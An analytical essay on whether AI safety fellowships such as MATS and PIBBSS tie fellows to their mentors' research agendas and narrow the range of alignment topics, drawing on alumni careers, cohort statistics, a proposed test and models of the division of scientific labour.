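| Johannes Treutlein | Evan Hubinger | Papers on AI systems that make predictions | Doctoral study at Berkeley, then testing alignment methods at Anthropic |
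| Nina Panickssery | Evan Hubinger | A method of steering a language model through its internal activity | Research scientist at Anthropic |
| Jesse Hoogland | Evan Hubinger | How AI systems develop during training | Director of Timaeus |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Evan Hubinger | Interpretability | Head of Apollo Research |
| Joseph Bloom | Neel Nanda | Interpretability | Head of model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute |
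| Thomas Larsen | John Wentworth, then Nate Soares | An overview of approaches to AI safety | AI policy, then forecasting |

Four of the six had the same mentor but worked on quite different things. Hoogland joined Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI, but during the programme he became interested in how AI systems change as they learn. He then helped organise two conferences that led to the developmental interpretability agenda, which Timaeus now pursues. The fellowship probably influenced his direction, but it didn't keep him on his mentor's subject.

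Treutlein stayed closer to his mentor. He wrote a paper with Hubinger on how to use predictive models safely, published a follow-up, and later joined Anthropic, as Hubinger had. His subject seems to have changed more than his professional circle. A comparison of topics alone would miss this tie, which could still affect which questions he hears about and whom he works with.

Bloom seems to have stayed closest to his fellowship topic. His mentor ran an interpretability stream, and his current job combines interpretability with work on monitoring AI systems and keeping them under human control. But he may have applied to that stream because he already wanted to do interpretability, so his career doesn't show that the fellowship kept him in the field.

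Larsen changed agenda the most. After two rounds of MATS he continued his research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. He now works at the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI. He says that without MATS he would have been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of uncertainty, because he liked the maths. The fellowship seems to have made him less attached to a topic he already favoured. It may do the same for many people who come from a doctorate in another subject.

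### Alumni who founded organisations

Founders have more reason than most alumni to stay on an agenda. Someone who has raised money and hired staff to study one approach can't easily say a year later that another looks better. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded an AI safety organisation or research team, and by January 2026 they had co-founded more than 30.

In the 2024 survey, one respondent described Timaeus as an organisation built on a research agenda from the fellowship period. This respondent thought that something like the agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS had probably brought it forward by more than a year. The respondent who reported founding Cadenza Labs thought it probably wouldn't have existed in any form without MATS. But founders can't observe what would have happened without the programme, and they may feel generous towards it because it helped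 them.

Hobbhahn says MATS was important to Apollo for a different reason. He says it let the founders get to know one another and see each other's research "without having to commit to anything in particular". The founders used the fellowship to compare people and ideas before they settled on an organisation, which is almost the reverse of lock-in. Once Apollo existed, though, it could still tie its staff to an agenda that some of them might not have chosen alone.

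### Kidd's defence

Critics raised a related concern, that fellows would defer to their mentors without examining the assumptions behind their work. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023), Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's directors, replied that MATS tells fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning that they should learn how a mentor thinks about the problem without simply accepting the mentor's view.

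He also described how the programme encourages this. Fellows spend far more time with one another than with their mentors, and MATS tried to mix streams in its housing and discussion groups. Speakers with opposing views gave seminars. One month into the in-person phase, fellows had to submit a plan describing the danger they wanted to reduce and how their project would help. Several fellows changed mentors during the programme when their interests diverged.

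The most direct evidence against lock-in is that some fellows changed mentors, which shows that they could leave an agenda even during those first few months. But Kidd doesn't say how many did, and people who leave a mentor halfway through a short programme are probably unusually sure of what they want. The later survey gives some support to his point about peers, since 82% of respondents rated their peers as a major part of the programme's value, compared with 72% for mentorship.

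Writing a research plan may lead a fellow to notice that her project doesn't matter, or it may give her practice in defending it. Kidd's measures also deal mainly with fellows' beliefs, while the lock-in argument is mainly about their opportunities. A fellow who has thought carefully about her mentor's assumptions can still end up with a paper, a reference and a job offer that all favour work on the mentor's agenda.

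### A feasible test

MATS could find out whether fellows become tied to an agenda by comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Suppose a mentor has room for two fellows and ranks six applicants. The second and third both wanted to join the stream, and the mentor thought highly of both, but only the second worked on its agenda.

Researchers could take the abstracts of the projects in each stream and measure their distance from the papers that both groups publish two and four years later. If $\bar d_{below}$ is the average distance for applicants just below the offer line and $\bar d_{above}$ is the average for fellows just above it, the estimated influence of the fellowship is

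$$\bar d_{below} - \bar d_{above}.$$

For example, suppose the average distance from the agenda is 0.80 for alignment papers in general, 0.60 for later papers by applicants just below the cutoff, and 0.50 for later papers by fellows just above it. The fellows' papers are 0.30 closer to the agenda than alignment papers in general. The papers by applicants who never joined the stream are 0.20 closer, so selection accounts for 0.20 of the fellows' difference and the fellowship for the remaining 0.10.

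Applicants just above and just below the cutoff for an offer are probably quite similar, even though mentors often use interviews and work tests as well as applications. For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list. In the three earlier cohorts tested in the May 2026 analysis, information from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows.

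The comparison should leave out papers that report the fellowship project, since these would make fellows look persistent even if they changed direction right after submitting. Such papers could still be appearing after two years, because the programme can last 15 months and publication takes time. A difference that remained after four years would be much better evidence of a lasting effect.

Some applicants who miss a place will reapply and get in. They should stay in the group set by their first ranking, because moving the most determined applicants into the other group would make the two less alike. If everyone above the line took part and 20% of the people below it later join a stream on the same agenda, dividing the difference of 0.10 between the groups by 0.80 gives a corrected estimate of 0.125.

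A larger problem is that the fellowship may keep people in alignment without tying them to any particular agenda. Fellows' papers would then be closer to the stream's projects simply because more of the rejected applicants had left the field. A second comparison, among fellows only, would separate these effects. Suppose two fellows both ranked an interpretability stream first and an AI control stream second. One narrowly gets into the interpretability stream, while the other narrowly misses it and joins the control stream. If both later work on interpretability, the stream made little difference. In the summer 2026 cohort, 50 fellows joined a stream they had ranked below their first choice, although not all of them will have narrowly missed a stream they preferred.

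The test would also have to include people who stop publishing, perhaps by classifying their job descriptions and blog posts. Otherwise it would miss those who moved into policy or joined a company that keeps its research private, and these may be the people who changed agenda most.

With one cohort, the test could detect only a fairly large effect. Suppose 60 people are close to the line on each side, 42 of the fellows and 30 of the others publish, and distances have a standard deviation of 0.15. The test would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10. With four cohorts of that size, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. If mentors kept their rankings from the summer 2024 cohort, the two-year comparison could begin now, and the four-year one could follow in 2028.

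## How fellowships affect the range of topics in alignment research

A fellowship can change which topics a field studies even if it ties nobody to an agenda. MATS chooses the mentors, the mentors decide which agendas to offer, and fellows join those agendas. Some fellows later become mentors themselves. An agenda that starts with many mentors could therefore attract more and more people, while one that starts with two or three could stop attracting new people.

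Some MATS alumni have already returned as mentors. Jesse Hoogland and Jessica Rumbelow were among the 23 mentors in winter 2023–24, and Marius Hobbhahn and Paul Riechers were among the 57 in summer 2025. All four helped found organisations that MATS advertises in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. Less prominent alumni may have returned too, so the full number is probably higher.

Alumni who return as mentors don't always teach the agenda they learned. Hobbhahn worked on interpretability during his fellowship, but in 2025 his fellows built monitors to catch AI systems that scheme against their users.

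A few established mentors have a lot of influence on the mix of topics. According to MATS, Neel Nanda had worked with about 60 fellows before the summer 2026 cohort, or about 13% of the programme's total at the time, which *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* puts at 446. In winter 2023–24, when money was short, MATS gave each place to the mentor for whom one more fellow seemed most valuable. An experienced mentor might get a fourth fellow before a newer one got a first, though not necessarily an eighth. Funders also mattered, because the number of fellows MATS could afford depended partly on how much they liked that cohort's mentors.

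When MATS had about 60 fellows in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, it recognised that backing too many mentors with one style of research could steer the whole field. Its summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has 604 full-time technical staff.

### An example with five agendas

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 20 on each of five agendas, so its effective number of topics is 5. A fellowship brings in 100 more people, 52 on one agenda and 12 on each of the others. The fellowship's effect on the range of topics depends on what the fellows do next.

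| After the fellowship | People on the largest agenda | People on each other agenda | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays | 72 | 32 | 4.3 |
| Half choose again and spread evenly | 56 | 36 | 4.8 |
| Half choose again and all pick the largest | 96 | 26 | 3.4 |

More generally, if an agenda has a share $s$ of a field of $N$ people, and a share $f$ of $m$ new fellows, its new share is

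$$s' = \frac{Ns + m\,[\,rf + (1-r)q\,]}{N+m},$$

where $r$ is the proportion of fellows who stay and $q$ is the share of the others who pick this agenda.

Lock-in would narrow the range of topics in alignment research if fellows would otherwise have spread out, but would keep it wider if they would otherwise have moved to popular topics. Research in other fields doesn't show which is more likely. American mathematicians moved away from the fields that Soviet newcomers had crowded, while machine learning researchers moved towards deep learning as it became popular.

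The effective number also depends on the next cohort. Suppose all 100 fellows stay and another 100 arrive. If the new fellows divide in the same way as the first cohort, the effective number falls again, to 3.9. If they match the field's current mix, it remains at 4.3. They would match it if mentors came from each agenda in proportion to its size and each took the same number of fellows. As in David's urn, the loop would then preserve an early imbalance without making it worse. If MATS instead picked mentors so that 20 new fellows joined each agenda, the effective number would rise to 4.7 without anyone from the first cohort changing agendas.

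MATS has enough mentor applicants to make that kind of choice. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, 115 prospective mentors applied for a cohort that had 57 mentors. In a discussion under his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd wrote that MATS uses a measure of research diversity when it selects mentors, and that it accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026.

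### How the mix at MATS has changed

The 52 in the example comes from the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, in which 52% of fellows' final presentations featured interpretability. These talks filled the first day of a two-day symposium. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a network's calculations, featured in 37% of presentations. MATS decided this was too much interpretability and planned to support more work on evaluations, AI control and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems that may be more capable than they are).

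The next cohort, in summer 2024, had 40 mentors, at least four of whom worked on governance. MATS said this was its broadest selection of mentors up to then.

By summer 2025, interpretability was no longer the largest category. MATS (2025) sorted the summer cohort's posters into tracks. The 63 posters outside the security track included 21 on oversight and control, 14 on evaluations, 11 on interpretability, 9 on agency and 8 on governance. The effective number for these five tracks is 4.4, fairly close to the maximum of 5.

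The drop from 52% to 17% exaggerates the change, because the later figure counts each poster under only one track, while the earlier one counts every presentation that featured interpretability. One poster in the evaluations track used a model's internal activity to study how it represents itself, and another in the control track steered models by editing their weights. Both could easily have counted as interpretability under the older method. Still, MATS's mix of topics changed considerably in a year and a half, so a fellowship's early concentration on one topic doesn't have to last.

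The balance was similar in summer 2026. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026) covers 34 empirical streams, including 13 on control and oversight, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities and 8 on interpretability. It leaves out Nanda's stream because that stream selects fellows separately. If it were included, about a quarter of the streams would be on interpretability. A stream can take one fellow or many, so a topic's share of streams may differ from its share of fellows.

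The same analysis suggests that mentors had more influence on the mix of topics than applicants did. About 600 people passed the main screen for empirical research. In the next round, 604 applicants chose at least one interpretability stream, 699 chose at least one on dangerous capabilities and 627 chose at least one on control. These figures include some people from other tracks, but most applicants must have been open to more than one agenda. Their eventual agenda depended largely on which mentors had room and wanted them.

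Mentors in different streams also looked for different skills. Strong mathematical skills were closely associated with being chosen by an interpretability stream, but hardly at all with being chosen by a control or capabilities stream. If mentors are right about what skills the work requires, a fellow might find it easier to move out of interpretability than into it.

A programme can cover a wider range of agendas while its research methods become less varied. Kidd wrote that MATS had been moving from theoretical to empirical mentors and agendas, and that many mentors now care mainly about how well fellows do machine learning research. A critic in the same discussion thought this had made fellows worse contributors to the field, and said that half of them could barely explain why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd disputed that figure but thought it was good that fellows now spend more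 time on experiments. Most of this change would not show up in a count by agenda, because control, evaluations and interpretability can all involve running experiments on language models.

### The mix in the whole field

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, is the most detailed recent count of papers and posts by agenda. It lists 772, not counting a separate section on individual AI companies.

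| Area | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling and studying models mostly from the outside | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Systems with many agents or many people's values | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to align AI | 25 | 3% |
| Safety by design | 13 | 2% |

The effective number of research areas is 4.5 out of a possible 7, because the three largest areas account for nearly 80% of the outputs. Some individual agendas within those three have more outputs than entire smaller areas. For example, sparse coding, which tries to break a network's activity into separate understandable features, has 44 outputs, while the whole area of agent foundations has 10.

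The count probably makes theory look smaller than it is. The reviewers say they mostly capture clear work on clear problems, and a theorist may spend a year on an idea before there is anything to list. One piece of work can also appear under several agendas, according to the review's *Methodology* page. A reader pointed out that three titles under one agenda didn't belong to real papers.

Interpretability has a similar share of technical staff. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 604 technical staff, of whom 122 (20%) are at organisations it classes as interpretability groups. But it gives each organisation only one label, so all 40 people counted at Anthropic are under interpretability, although Anthropic also works on control and many other topics. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers are in a miscellaneous group.

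Agent foundations is small enough for the loop to matter a lot. The three active organisations labelled as working on it have 8 staff in total, after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute closed its technical work in 2024. MATS had an agent foundations stream in summer 2026. With so few people in the area, one mentor who stops taking fellows could noticeably reduce the number of newcomers.

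### Two criticisms of the field's focus

In 2023 an independent writer published *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (MATS was then called SERI MATS). In most of the letter, the writer asks for more teaching in the philosophy and methods of science. The writer argues that MATS should teach these directly because fellows have only a few months with a mentor, while university students can absorb them from a supervisor over several years.

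The letter's author also thought that newcomers paid far too much attention to language models. Methods in machine learning come and go, and leading companies planned to use language models to help design later systems, which might work quite differently. Research on aligning today's models might then be of little use for the systems that matter most. The author cited AI researcher Yann LeCun's prediction that nobody would be using the current type of language model in five years.

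More than three years later, most alignment researchers still study language models, so specialising in them in 2023 hasn't yet proved a mistake. But the argument doesn't depend on LeCun's date. The important question is how much of what researchers learn from language models would carry over to a different kind of system. One commenter thought a lot would, since solving alignment for current systems would be excellent practice for later ones. The commenter also pointed out that researchers can run experiments on software very quickly, which makes it harder to stay wrong for long.

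MATS replied that its fellows already had workshops on research strategy, and that it supported a few approaches based on human values and the brain. In the discussion, the letter's author argued that, with limited people and time, the field should develop only five to seven conceptual approaches to alignment, or even fewer. The two sides were therefore closer on the number of approaches than the letter suggests, and the author objected mainly to which ones newcomers chose.

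*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes a more social cause of concentration. Many alignment researchers live in the same few places, rely on the same funders and publish on the same forums, so their ideas get too little outside scrutiny and they gather in a few areas instead of trying a wider range of approaches.

Transformer's main example is mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it misguided and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers who study language processing complained that newcomers were rediscovering existing methods. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand from students seeking advisors and funders seeking grantees pushed some academics towards the subject.

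Here students and money draw senior researchers to a topic, rather than the other way around. Even if a fellowship chose a perfectly balanced set of mentors, there could still be too few jobs and grants outside the popular areas. But a trend can also weaken quickly. Transformer reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work in the week the article appeared.

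A close community has advantages too. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Researchers can also share work informally faster than they can publish it. Hobbhahn said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in such a quick-moving field. But these advantages don't show that researchers are working on the right topics.

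Perhaps the best defence of concentrating on a few topics is that people go where they can make progress. Researchers can test an interpretability method on a real model this week, whereas an older theoretical problem may have no known next step. If so, spreading researchers evenly across topics would waste the effort of many of them.

### When concentration is a mistake

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) studied how a scientific community should divide itself between rival approaches to a problem. His central point is that the best division for the community can differ from the one that results when each researcher picks the approach they think is most likely to work.

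For example, suppose ten researchers can work on approach A or approach B. With all ten on it, A has a 55% chance of success. With five people on each, A has a 50% chance and B has 30%. If the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - (1-0.50)(1-0.30) = 0.65.$$

The community should therefore split, even though every researcher would be right to say that A is more promising. But if five people working on B had only a 5% chance of success, splitting would give an overall chance of 52.5%, and all ten should work on A. The defence of concentration holds only in the second case, and knowing that A is ahead isn't enough to tell which case applies.

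Kitcher argued that ambition can help spread researchers across approaches. Suppose ten researchers all work on approach A, which has a 55% chance of success. If each is equally likely to get the credit, each has a 5.5% chance of getting it. If one moves to approach B, A's chance of success falls to 54%, and B has a 10% chance with one person working on it. Assuming each approach is equally likely to be first if both succeed, the person who moved has about a 7% chance of getting the credit, so even someone who cares only about recognition has a reason to move.

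This incentive may be weaker for a fellow. In Kitcher's model, researchers lose by joining a crowd because they share one prize, but a fellow on a popular agenda may find more mentors, collaborators and jobs. The model also assumes that people know each approach's chance of success, that everybody will recognise a solution, and that one successful approach is enough. Alignment researchers disagree about all three. If safe AI needs several approaches that work together, as MATS and the letter's author both thought possible, neglecting one of them would do more harm than in Kitcher's model.

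### Settling too early

Researchers also have to learn which approaches are promising, and what they learn depends on what they try. Kevin Zollman (2010), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, simulated scientists who repeatedly choose between two methods. In each round, a scientist uses the method she thinks is better, then updates her beliefs based on how often it worked for her and on the results of the scientists she is connected to.

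Suppose an established method works 50% of the time and a new one works 55% of the time, but nobody knows the new one's success rate. If scientists try the new method ten times, there is a 26% chance that it will succeed in fewer than half of the attempts. If they all hear about that result and give up on the method, they will never find out that it was better. After 400 attempts, the chance of such a misleading result would be only about 2%.

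Zollman found that communities in which everyone hears every result settle faster but more often settle on the worse method. With fewer connections, some scientists miss discouraging early results and keep testing. Stubborn scientists, who start with strong beliefs and need a lot of evidence to change them, have the same effect. But a community that is both stubborn and poorly connected can take far too long to agree. Communities therefore need to keep testing different methods long enough to learn from them, but eventually agree on one.

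One of Zollman's examples is the cause of stomach ulcers. Some doctors had suspected bacteria, but researchers mostly dropped the idea after a large study in 1954 failed to find them in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

Mild lock-in could therefore benefit alignment research even when it is bad for the researcher. Someone who stays on an unfashionable agenda because it would be hard to move may produce the results that show it was worth studying. Lock-in is most useful in the kind of close, fast-sharing community that Transformer describes. But it can preserve only the variety that already exists. If half of each cohort joins one agenda, lock-in will keep the field concentrated for longer.

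In Zollman's model, scientists choose between two fixed methods and can tell whether each attempt succeeded, whereas alignment researchers invent new agendas and often argue about what a result means. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that limiting communication helps only when learning is difficult, for instance because the community is small, the experiments are few or the methods are nearly equally good. Learning in alignment may well be difficult in this sense, but that is a judgement about the field that the simulations can't confirm.

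### Recruiting from other disciplines

Another way to widen a field is to recruit people from other fields. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems), now called Principles of Intelligence, began its fellowship in 2022. It invites researchers from subjects such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics and philosophy to spend about three months on a question in AI safety with a mentor who works in AI safety.

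MATS fellows usually join a mentor's agenda, but here the fellow is supposed to supply much of the project's novelty. This can widen the range of topics in a way that moving researchers between existing agendas cannot. In the example with 20 researchers on each of five agendas, the effective number is already five, the maximum for five agendas. If ten newcomers start a sixth agenda, it rises to 5.8.

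The newcomers may not stay on the sixth agenda, though. A biologist who goes into AI safety moves much further than someone who goes from interpretability to control, and papers that far from a researcher's earlier work usually do worse. After three months she may need a job, and the easiest one to get may be on a popular agenda. Doctoral students who started further from their supervisors' topics went on to cover only a slightly wider range, and they had years to establish themselves.

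The research group Simplex shows both the promise of this approach and the difficulty of measuring it. Its founders, the neuroscientist Adam Shai and the physicist Paul Riechers, used a theory from the physics of complex systems to predict patterns in the internal activity of neural networks. Shai did some of this work with support from PIBBSS, and Riechers was a MATS fellow for part of it, so neither programme deserves all the credit. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists Simplex under interpretability, one of the field's largest agendas, so its categories do not show that the founders brought in ideas from another science.

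PIBBSS is also much smaller, with about 5 staff in 2025 compared with 20 at MATS, so even if it were very successful, it would have less effect on the overall mix of topics. Kidd has suggested a long-term comparison of what people achieve after different training programmes, including PIBBSS. To show whether outside recruits broaden the field, the comparison would have to record their methods as well as their topics, and check both again several years after the fellowship.
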